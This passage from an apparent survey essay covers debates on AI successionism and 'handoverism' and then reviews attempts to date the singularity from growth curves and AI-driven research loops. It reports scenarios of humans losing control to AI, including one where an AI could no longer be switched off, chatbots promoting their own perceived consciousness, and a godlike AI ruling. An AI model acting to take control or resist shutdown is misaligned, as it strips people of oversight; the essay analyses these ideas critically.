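Another difficulty is knowing whether a machine meets the conditions. Chalmers's and Schneider's arguments about emulations showed how hard it would be to verify consciousness even in a copy of a human brain. The condition about force is easier to check, but it allows a great deal, including what happened to the buyers in the supermarkets, since nobody used force on them.

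Alexander concludes that a successor we could be proud of won't appear by default. He adds that making one would take the same work as making an AI we could trust to decide humanity's fate. If he is right, people who want a worthy successor should support the same research for now as people who want no successor, and both groups have reason to object when companies skip it.

### A comforting idea

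Jan Kulveit, lead author on the gradual disempowerment paper, thinks that successionism would spread even if it were false. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he begins with an AI developer who has heard the arguments that AI may end badly. She wants to think of herself as a good person, but she is speeding up something that may be a disaster. She may also grieve at the thought that machines will outdo everything humans are proud of.

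Someone troubled by her work on AI can find relief in successionism, the view that the end of humanity is progress. If she believes this, she can see her work as heroic because it helps bring that progress about. Kulveit argues that people keep recombining old ideas until they find a combination that gives this kind of relief. These ideas include disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism, the picture of AIs as our children, and the belief that history has a direction. He expects the pressure to find such relief to be strongest among people close to AI development.

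Chatbots might help spread the idea that machine succession should be welcomed. Kulveit points out that some versions spread softer forms of it, such as talk of partnership between humans and AI, because users protect and promote chatbots that seem conscious.

This could explain why someone holds the view, but it can't show that the view is wrong, because a comforting belief can still be true. One reader complained that Kulveit was psychologising his opponents before answering them, and that he could have written almost the same post about people who fear AI. Kulveit conceded that he could have used several examples. Successionists also diagnose their opponents. According to Landymore, Lanier told Price that some AI researchers regard loyalty to humans as a "reprehensible mind virus". Neither diagnosis gives an outsider a reason to choose between the two sides.

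Kulveit's direct arguments, in an appendix, are more useful. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some future handover might be desirable, then act as if they had defended the handover that is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Someone can accept the modest claim and still oppose the likely handover.

He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral wisdom. Some users of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, became emotionally dependent on it and campaigned for AI rights, although few people would want it to run the future. A more capable system might convince almost everybody that it was a worthy successor without being one, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to identify the successor by talking to it.

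Kulveit's last argument is about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. A successionist might answer that later generations might freely choose machine heirs. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might one day decide to hand over to machines after long reflection, but says this would be very different from being pushed into it by competition.

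### Whether transhumanists want the same thing

Émile Torres, who also wrote the Truthdig article, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the attention to successionism hides a larger group. According to Torres, many technologists who reject machine successors still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as those posthumans are extensions of themselves. Altman, for example, has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain preserved and digitised after his death.

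On this account, Musk and Page agreed that something should replace humanity and disagreed only about what it should be. Torres adds that people who hold this view can say they oppose human extinction because they count posthumans as human.

Torres is right that the word "humanity" often changes its meaning in these discussions. But it matters who the successors are and how they came about. A woman who uploads herself to live longer is not doing what Page recommended, even if the outcome is the same in biological terms. She expects, perhaps wrongly, to survive the procedure and isn't volunteering to be replaced.

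Many transhumanists would say they want to add posthumans to the world and leave everyone else alone. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it totally implausible. Torres argues that once posthumans ran everything, unmodified people would be useless to them but still consume resources, so there is no reason to expect posthumans to keep unmodified people around for more than a brief moment.

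Defenders of coexistence can answer that usefulness isn't the only reason to let someone live. People support relatives who can't work, and Brazil tries, not always successfully, to keep loggers and miners out of the lands of isolated tribes. The first posthumans would have unmodified parents, brothers and friends. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so posthumans who could use the rest might lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans.

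Posthumans might not support unmodified humans, however, even if doing so took little of their wealth. A billionaire could support a stranger for life with money he would never miss, but few strangers receive such support. The dangerous period would come before anyone could collect sunlight in space, while posthumans and everyone else still needed the same land. Posthumans' affection for their unmodified relatives might also fade over a few generations.

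Coexistence is possible, but it would probably require laws to protect unmodified people, and the posthumans would have to keep wanting to obey them. Torres's objection is strongest against people who plan for posthumans but leave those protections for later, and weaker against the idea that someone may change her own mind or body without wanting unmodified people to disappear.

### Handing over control while surviving

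In late 2026, the argument moved from whether humans should survive to whether they should stay in charge. "Handoverism" is the view that humans will or should cede control of their future to AI while they go on living. Humans would be replaced only in the sense that they had lost control.

In *Against Against Handover*, published in October, Alexander complained that critics were confusing this view with successionism. He regards killing people or overriding their interests as very bad, but thinks that AIs in power might serve our interests better than human politicians do, if they shared those interests. In what he calls the liberal outlook, a government provides services such as public order. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

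The mildest of Alexander's five proposals is to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. Human soldiers can refuse a tyrant's orders, but AI soldiers might not. If an AI army obeyed the president, the president could seize power at any time, and if it needed orders from three officials, those three could do so together.

He calls this "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's principles and overthrew elected governments in that role in 1960 and 1980. Soldiers loyal to democracy have to decide for themselves when a government has betrayed it. Human troops may disobey officers who get this wrong, but AI soldiers that all shared the same values might make the same mistake together.

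In another proposal, Alexander imagines an AI presidential candidate that never lies, wants only to serve people, and is closer to your opinions than any human candidate. He asks whether you would vote for a worse candidate because the better one was an AI. A further proposal would give every citizen an AI that votes as they would if they were smarter and had thousands of hours to spare. Citizens could overrule their AI at any time.

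In the boldest version, called "God", people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version. She asks how anyone could establish that such a machine was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to be ruled by it.

These proposals differ most in whether people could reverse them. An AI president could lose the next election, and a citizen could overrule her AI representative the same day. People could vote out the godlike machine only if it let them. The milder proposals become harder to reverse when combined, because only AI soldiers could remove an AI president who refused to leave office.

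People also disagree about whether humans should still decide for themselves once machines have better judgment, and no test of the machine could settle that. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said in a lecture at Harvard that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgment. *The Silent Consensus*, which he adapted from the lecture, argues that the arrival of cleverer machines shouldn't remove that standing either. A man of forty might be happier if his wise mother chose his job and his wife, but he would probably prefer to choose them himself. Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection overlooks this preference, since people who gladly let a pilot fly the plane still expect to choose the destination.

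Ball thinks many people in the industry privately regard the end of human control as inevitable, including some who hate the idea. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of handoverism, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Teslo's figure is a rough guess based on conversations, and she had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks when she wrote.

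The dispute then reached the heads of the companies. On 25 November, Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports objections from Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Both run projects that compete with Anthropic's, so they also had a commercial reason to object.

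Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the suggestion that he wanted this "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as writing that autocrats have always claimed to decide better than voters, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He is often willing to let AI do tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug alone, but he distinguished these from governing people. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because they praise human agency while selling products that automate more and more work.

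Amodei's distinction is clear in principle, but it may not hold under competition. The supermarkets never asked an AI to govern anyone, yet Parliament became unable to switch the AI off, and Ball describes the same process for companies in general. A country could therefore reject handoverism at every election and still end up with something very similar.

Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that opponents of a handover have no workable alternative. He says most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but they have no better plan and speak vaguely of democracy. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the rest, and to keep those AIs ahead of any that might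 endanger the world. But he says that people will quickly lose control on the present path. His plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

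## Dating the singularity from growth curves

Who should succeed us is a more urgent question if the singularity could come in ten years than if it will take two hundred. Several writers have tried to predict the date by extending growth curves for quantities such as population, economic output or computing power. The date they get depends heavily on the kind of curve they choose.

### Growth that reaches infinity

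Money in a savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially. Each year's growth is proportional to the amount N already there, so dN/dt = kN, where k = 0.02. The balance doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every future date.

Now suppose the bank pays a higher rate on larger balances. A more general equation covers both cases:

dN/dt = kN^r

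If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as N rises, and N reaches infinity at a finite time. Starting from N₀ at time zero, the solution is

N(t) = [N₀^(1−r) − (r−1)kt]^(−1/(r−1))

The part in square brackets shrinks steadily, and N diverges when it hits zero, at

t* = 1 / [(r−1)kN₀^(r−1)]

When r is 2, the curve is a hyperbola and t* is one divided by the current growth rate. A quantity now growing at 2% a year therefore reaches infinity in 50 years. It doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after another 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years.

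Nothing in a bank or on a planet becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by the date it diverges. We can't predict from the equation alone what will happen instead.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this kind of curve to the human population. They worked in an electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois and had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. People can talk and cooperate, so the three engineers supposed that a larger population would be better at overcoming nature and would grow faster. Their best fit was

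N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This makes r about 2.01, very close to a hyperbola. The formula typically missed the estimates by only 7%. It diverges 0.87 of the way through 2026, which is Friday, 13 November. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke, but the fit was real.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula |
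|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | about 5.7 billion | 3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion | 14% |

The formula predicted world population well for over thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. On that date, a little over eight billion people were alive.

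Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast therefore seemed to improve as the date approached. But when they ran the formula backwards, they got a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They treated this as fun, though it showed how badly the formula could fail outside the period its data covered.

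It was bound to fail before 2026 for biological reasons. Growth of 14% a year would have required more than one baby a year for every seven people, including men, children and the very old. With a year to go, almost every person would have needed to have a baby.

In fact it failed earlier, because people chose to have fewer children. The engineers had recommended halving the birth rate to hold the population steady. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960, but the population is still growing because the death rate has fallen too.

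Alexander (2019) attributes the failure to slowing population growth. More people used to produce more inventions, which supported still more people, but this feedback loop stopped accelerating when population growth slowed. He suggests AI could restart it, because money could then buy AI researchers directly. The loop can run only as fast as its slowest step, which was raising children. Machines would remove that step, but another, such as building power stations, would then limit the pace.

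### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output has followed a similar path. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists how long world output took to double: a thousand years up to the year 1000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after that has been slower still, whereas extending the curve in 1975 would have predicted faster doublings.

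Hanson doubted that history was one accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. The best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for a combination of three exponentials. In the exponential model, the economy grows at a steady rate for a very long time, then moves to a much faster one.

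| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020, by the model's definition | 6.3 years |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version of the model, in which industry doubles output every 15 years, gives a doubling time of anywhere from less than three weeks to four years.

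An economy that doubles every two weeks can't depend on workers who take eighteen years to raise. It would need manufactured workers, such as the emulations Hanson wrote about elsewhere. So although his model covers only output, a new growth mode this fast would probably mean that humans had lost their leading role.

The model is much less informative about when this would happen. It gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates, both already past, and 2072 if the growth of animal brains is a better guide. Another way of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also tested the models on data that stopped in 1900. The simpler one forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The one he preferred forecast only 22-fold because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that timing was harder to estimate than growth rates.

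Hanson's own dates varied too. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he put a switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he said a faster growth mode might arrive within about fifty years. By December 2000, he had written that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

Under the model he preferred, output should have been speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, but it still takes more than twenty years to double. If we start from twenty years instead, jumps the size of the earlier ones give a new doubling time of four to seven weeks, which is almost as astonishing as the original forecast. The greater weakness is that the forecast rests on only two or three earlier jumps. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, add that the model treats those jumps as inevitable.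 If the industrial revolution needed a historical accident, such as the rise of Protestantism, we can infer very little from its date about when the next revolution will come.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Other writers reasoned that machines could match humans once they had as much computing power as a brain, and that the price of computing was falling steadily enough to predict when that would happen.

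Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

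This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina, and nobody knows whether it does. Moravec was also estimating the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's job. He thought the figure was probably too low for simulating actual neurons, so we can't use it to predict when anyone could run an emulation.

Moravec revised his forecast several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he estimated the brain's speed at one trillion operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped a supercomputer would reach that speed in twenty years. In *Mind Children* he raised the estimate to ten trillion and expected a $10,000 machine to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* he raised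 it to a hundred trillion and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

If computers double in power every eighteen months, a hundredfold error in the estimate of the power needed shifts the predicted date by only about ten years. Moravec postponed his date by more than forty years mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine and based his forecast on a cheap one instead.

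Moravec's hardware forecast has turned out well. In 1999, he noted in *Rise of the Robots*, a $1,600 laptop could execute about 500 million instructions a second. The RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that Nvidia launched in 2025 at about $2,000, does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is 200,000 times as many, or a doubling about every eighteen months. The card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer, and an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but an error of a factor of two would change the date by only a year and a half.

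Yet plugging in this card does not produce a humanlike robot. The largest computers had passed Moravec's figure long before, and none of them could think like a person. Vinge (2010) observed in *The Technological Singularity* that they had reached petaflops, or a thousand trillion operations a second, ten times what Moravec thought a brain needed.

Moravec thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one imitation human when millions of real ones were available. But companies later filled whole buildings with expensive chips to train language models, because one trained model can serve millions of customers, which no human can.

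Training also takes far more computing than Moravec's figure suggests. A large language model of the early 2020s could plausibly take 10²⁵ operations to train. A machine that does 100 trillion operations a second would need more than three thousand years to do that. Moravec partly foresaw this problem and suggested that factories might train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy what they had learned. Such a computer would still need about three years to train this model.

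In 1998, Hans Moravec compared progress in computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. It had covered arithmetic in the valleys and reached chess in the foothills. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century, or by about 2048. It is too early to test that date, but programs that talk fluently came well before robots that can reliably clear a table. No one could have predicted that order from his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain.

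### Vinge's window

Vinge relied on the same trend. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave definite years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous three decades promising it within thirty years.

Vinge also reported wide disagreement among experts about the hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the machines could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

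The two minorities' estimates differed by a factor of ten million. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that shifts the date by about 35 years, which is longer than Vinge's whole window. A hundredfold error would shift it by only about ten years.

Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if the pessimists were right. Individual processors did stop getting much faster around 2005, but designers put many of them side by side, as in the graphics card, and total computing power kept growing. In 2010 Vinge kept his predicted window for the singularity and said that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection.

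Vinge was more careful than Moravec about what hardware could deliver. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The petaflop machines of 2010 therefore don't contradict his forecast, which runs to the end of 2030. But we can't predict from the hardware trend whether the software will be ready by then.

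### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each technology helps people make the next, so he expects the pace of progress to grow exponentially. Bess restates his example in *Appendix L*. At the pace of 2000, all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken twenty years. People would make that much progress again in fourteen years, and then again in seven.

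If every such step took half as long as the one before, the steps would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the pace instead doubled every ten years, the first four steps would take about 13, 7, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress would never become infinite. The two curves begin almost identically, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from the first two steps alone.

Kurzweil's growth curve is exponential, so it does not become infinite in 2045. He chose that year in *The Singularity Is Near* because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. If that power doubles every year, a threshold of a million times would have given 2035. Nobody has shown that human affairs would change at one of these thresholds rather than the other.

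Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse than Moravec's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a computer costing $1,000 in 1999 money to match it in 2019. The graphics card costs about that much after inflation, but it runs at a two-hundredth of the speed. Even Nvidia's highest figure for the card, which counts very low-precision arithmetic, is only about a sixth of his forecast.

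Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. This prediction looks better than the hardware forecast behind it. Chatbots already fool many people in short conversations, although a long interrogation by an expert would be harder to pass. Much of the ability therefore arrived before the hardware in Kurzweil's forecast, but years after supercomputers had passed the level in Moravec's.

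Kurzweil's admirers point to his forecasting record. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 ten years off and 1 wrong. The magazine found them difficult and contentious to mark. Even a high score from fair marking would be limited evidence for his singularity forecast, because someone can be very good at predicting portable computers and still be wrong about superhuman minds.

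### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis had studied accelerating change before Kurzweil's 2005 book. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how Modis combined lists of turning points in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, including himself. Kurzweil used the resulting "canonical milestones" in a chart of accelerating progress.

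In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) accused Kurzweil of working without scientific rigour, and in particular of failing to check his data meticulously, define his terms precisely or estimate the uncertainties.

The uncertainties matter because most of the milestone dates are averages of several events, which can make a vague transition look precise. People also know far more about recent history, so they might list the printing press and the internet separately but include nothing from a hundred million years of bacterial life. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from how people chose the milestones. This counts against Modis's use of them as well as Kurzweil's.

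Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always turns out to follow an S-curve. The usual equation is

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/M)

where M is a ceiling. When N is a tenth of M, growth is only a tenth slower than exponential, so the bend is easy to miss. Modis takes this as roughly the point that Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, where growth seems to take off. If he is right, only about a tenfold increase remains.

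But an exponential curve has no knee. The point where it seems to take off depends on the scale of the graph. Kevin Kelly similarly objects in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the singularity will always appear to be about to happen. Modis is surely right that growth has a ceiling, but he can't find it from a point that changes with the graph's scale.

The history of chips also suggests caution about predicting limits. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about three micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that miniaturisation was nearing its end. The industry found ways round every problem they listed. A ceiling at ten times today's computing power may stop superhuman machines, but if the ceiling is ten million times today's level, they could arrive long before growth slows.

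Modis made a forecast that others can check. According to an update to his *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, whereas his S-curve puts the next one around 2033. He has seen none of the three, and he takes their absence as confirmation that we don't need the idea of a singularity.

It is unclear how Modis could have recognized a milestone so soon. OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018, and few people at the time would have listed it as a milestone alongside the origin of life. Modis also thinks the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. That date falls between Kurzweil's two, and Kurzweil's predictions involve many of the same technologies. The two men disagree much less about the next decade than about whether change will keep accelerating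 after it.

### The record of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala instead studied past predictions about AI. Their database contained 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint for predictions that gave a range.

The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of them as expert and 33 as non-expert. AI was 16 to 25 years in the future in 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that both groups' predictions resembled the 15 that had already failed.

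They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, in the hope that it will save them. They could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictors, and only 12 of those had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. So this kind of wishful thinking does not explain the dates.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and amateurs was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the study's public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The study is therefore not evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about when strong AI will arrive.

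The finding that predictions cluster may still hold, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Experts and non-experts together put 34 of the 95 dates between 16 and 25 years ahead. Such dates are convenient because they are close enough to make the work seem important but too far away to check for most of a career. Published predictions are also a biased sample, since someone who expects AI in five hundred years has little reason to write about it.

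The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look. By 2012, a prediction made in 1960 for 1980 had failed, but one made for 2060 could not have failed yet. Any list of failures will therefore overrepresent short-range predictions, even if long-range ones turn out to be just as wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's best criticism, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that forecasters often go straight from faster chips to AI without arguing that the remaining problems need only steady work rather than new insights. Steady work is fairly predictable, which is why chip makers could plan around Moore's law. New insights are hard to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a famous problem.

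Vinge's window fits the cluster well, since its midpoint, 2017, was 24 years away when he wrote. Moravec's hope in the late 1970s for a sufficient supercomputer in twenty years also fits. Kurzweil's predicted date for the Turing test was similarly distant at first, thirty years away in 1999, but he has not moved it, so at the end of 2026 it is three years away.

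## Dating the singularity from AI that improves AI

Forecasters could extrapolate the trend in chip speeds, but nobody had a similar trend for the research needed to build intelligent machines. So far, the pace of that research has depended on the people doing it. If AI systems take over the work, its pace will depend on how good those systems are, and they will improve as the work goes on. The date of the singularity would then depend mostly on whether Good's loop of AI improving AI speeds up or slows down.

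For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They write that many in the field expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, because they think it will automate AI research itself.

### From human-level AI to something far beyond it

Chalmers set out the argument in three premises. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if they do, AI more intelligent than the cleverest human will follow. The third is that this will be followed by AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He made an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

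He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010, he wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have it, should be able to do the same much faster. This is a better reason to think AI is possible than to expect it by any particular date, since evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet to work with. The second premise requires that AI be built by a method engineers can easily improve. Brain emulation may not be such a method, because improving an emulation of an ordinary brain only makes it more accurate.

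The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, the 49th improvement takes them past a hundred times the starting level. But Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, and machines would never become much more capable than the first ones to overtake us.

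### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks something like the second sequence is more likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

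He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and the ones left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

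He also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

His last objection is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. Computing power for chess programs grew exponentially while their ratings rose in roughly a straight line. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

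Chalmers supported proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to do what Turing did.

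Thorstad is right about Turing, but his chess example depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a player with a 400-point lead is ten times as likely to win as to lose, ignoring draws. So if ratings rise linearly, the odds of beating an old program grow exponentially. Chalmers had already pointed out that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Measuring how much faster research goes is safer, because time doesn't depend on how we measure intelligence.

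The fishing argument also omits the growth in research effort. Chips kept improving through those four decades because companies put about eighteen times as much research into them. A loop in which AI improves AI would add researchers automatically, so we need to know whether their number grows faster than improvements become harder to find.

Thorstad argues against a very ambitious version of the singularity hypothesis. He allows that, despite diminishing returns, research may still go "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That might be enough for succession. The supermarkets in an earlier section lost control of their ordering to AIs that were only somewhat better and cheaper than human buyers.

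### The returns question

The central question, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts it, is whether doubling the research effort going into AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, would make the algorithms at least twice as good.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. Its algorithms take six months to become twice as efficient, and the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.4 times as much work as the last, the next takes about four months and the one after that takes three. At that rate, all later doublings would happen within about twenty months of the start, unless something stopped the process first. If each doubling instead needs four times as much work, the next takes a year, then two years, then four.

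Economists use r for the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when total research effort doubles once. If AI does the research, its progress accelerates when r is above 1 and keeps a constant pace when r is exactly 1, which means each doubling in efficiency needs twice as much work as the last. If each doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much work as the last, r is about 2. If it needs four times as much, r is a half.

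In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI progress probably could accelerate. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions. They cite studies of three areas of AI research with central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董's Chinese news report on the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If research were fully automated and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

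In the simple example above, the pace becomes ten times faster after seven doublings of efficiency if r is 1.9, but only after twenty if r is 1.2. Seven doublings make the algorithms 128 times as efficient, and twenty make them about a million times as efficient. By one measure, the efficiency of training a language model rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is fewer than ten doublings. Nobody knows whether a further millionfold improvement is possible.

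The estimates of r are also weak. Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree so much mainly because the existing work uses flawed data and models. For example, researchers have estimated the effort behind language models by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas borrowed from the rest of AI.

### Whether the loop is already sustaining itself

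Today's AI mostly helps human researchers, so we can also ask whether that help is already enough to keep AI progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three numbers: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort a more capable AI adds. If the product is above one, the acceleration can continue without more people or chips.

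They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Using existing estimates for the first two numbers, they calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Early estimates did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. To meet the 15% threshold, they would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

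On these figures, the loop isn't yet sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from people judging their own work. But they expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves, noting that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

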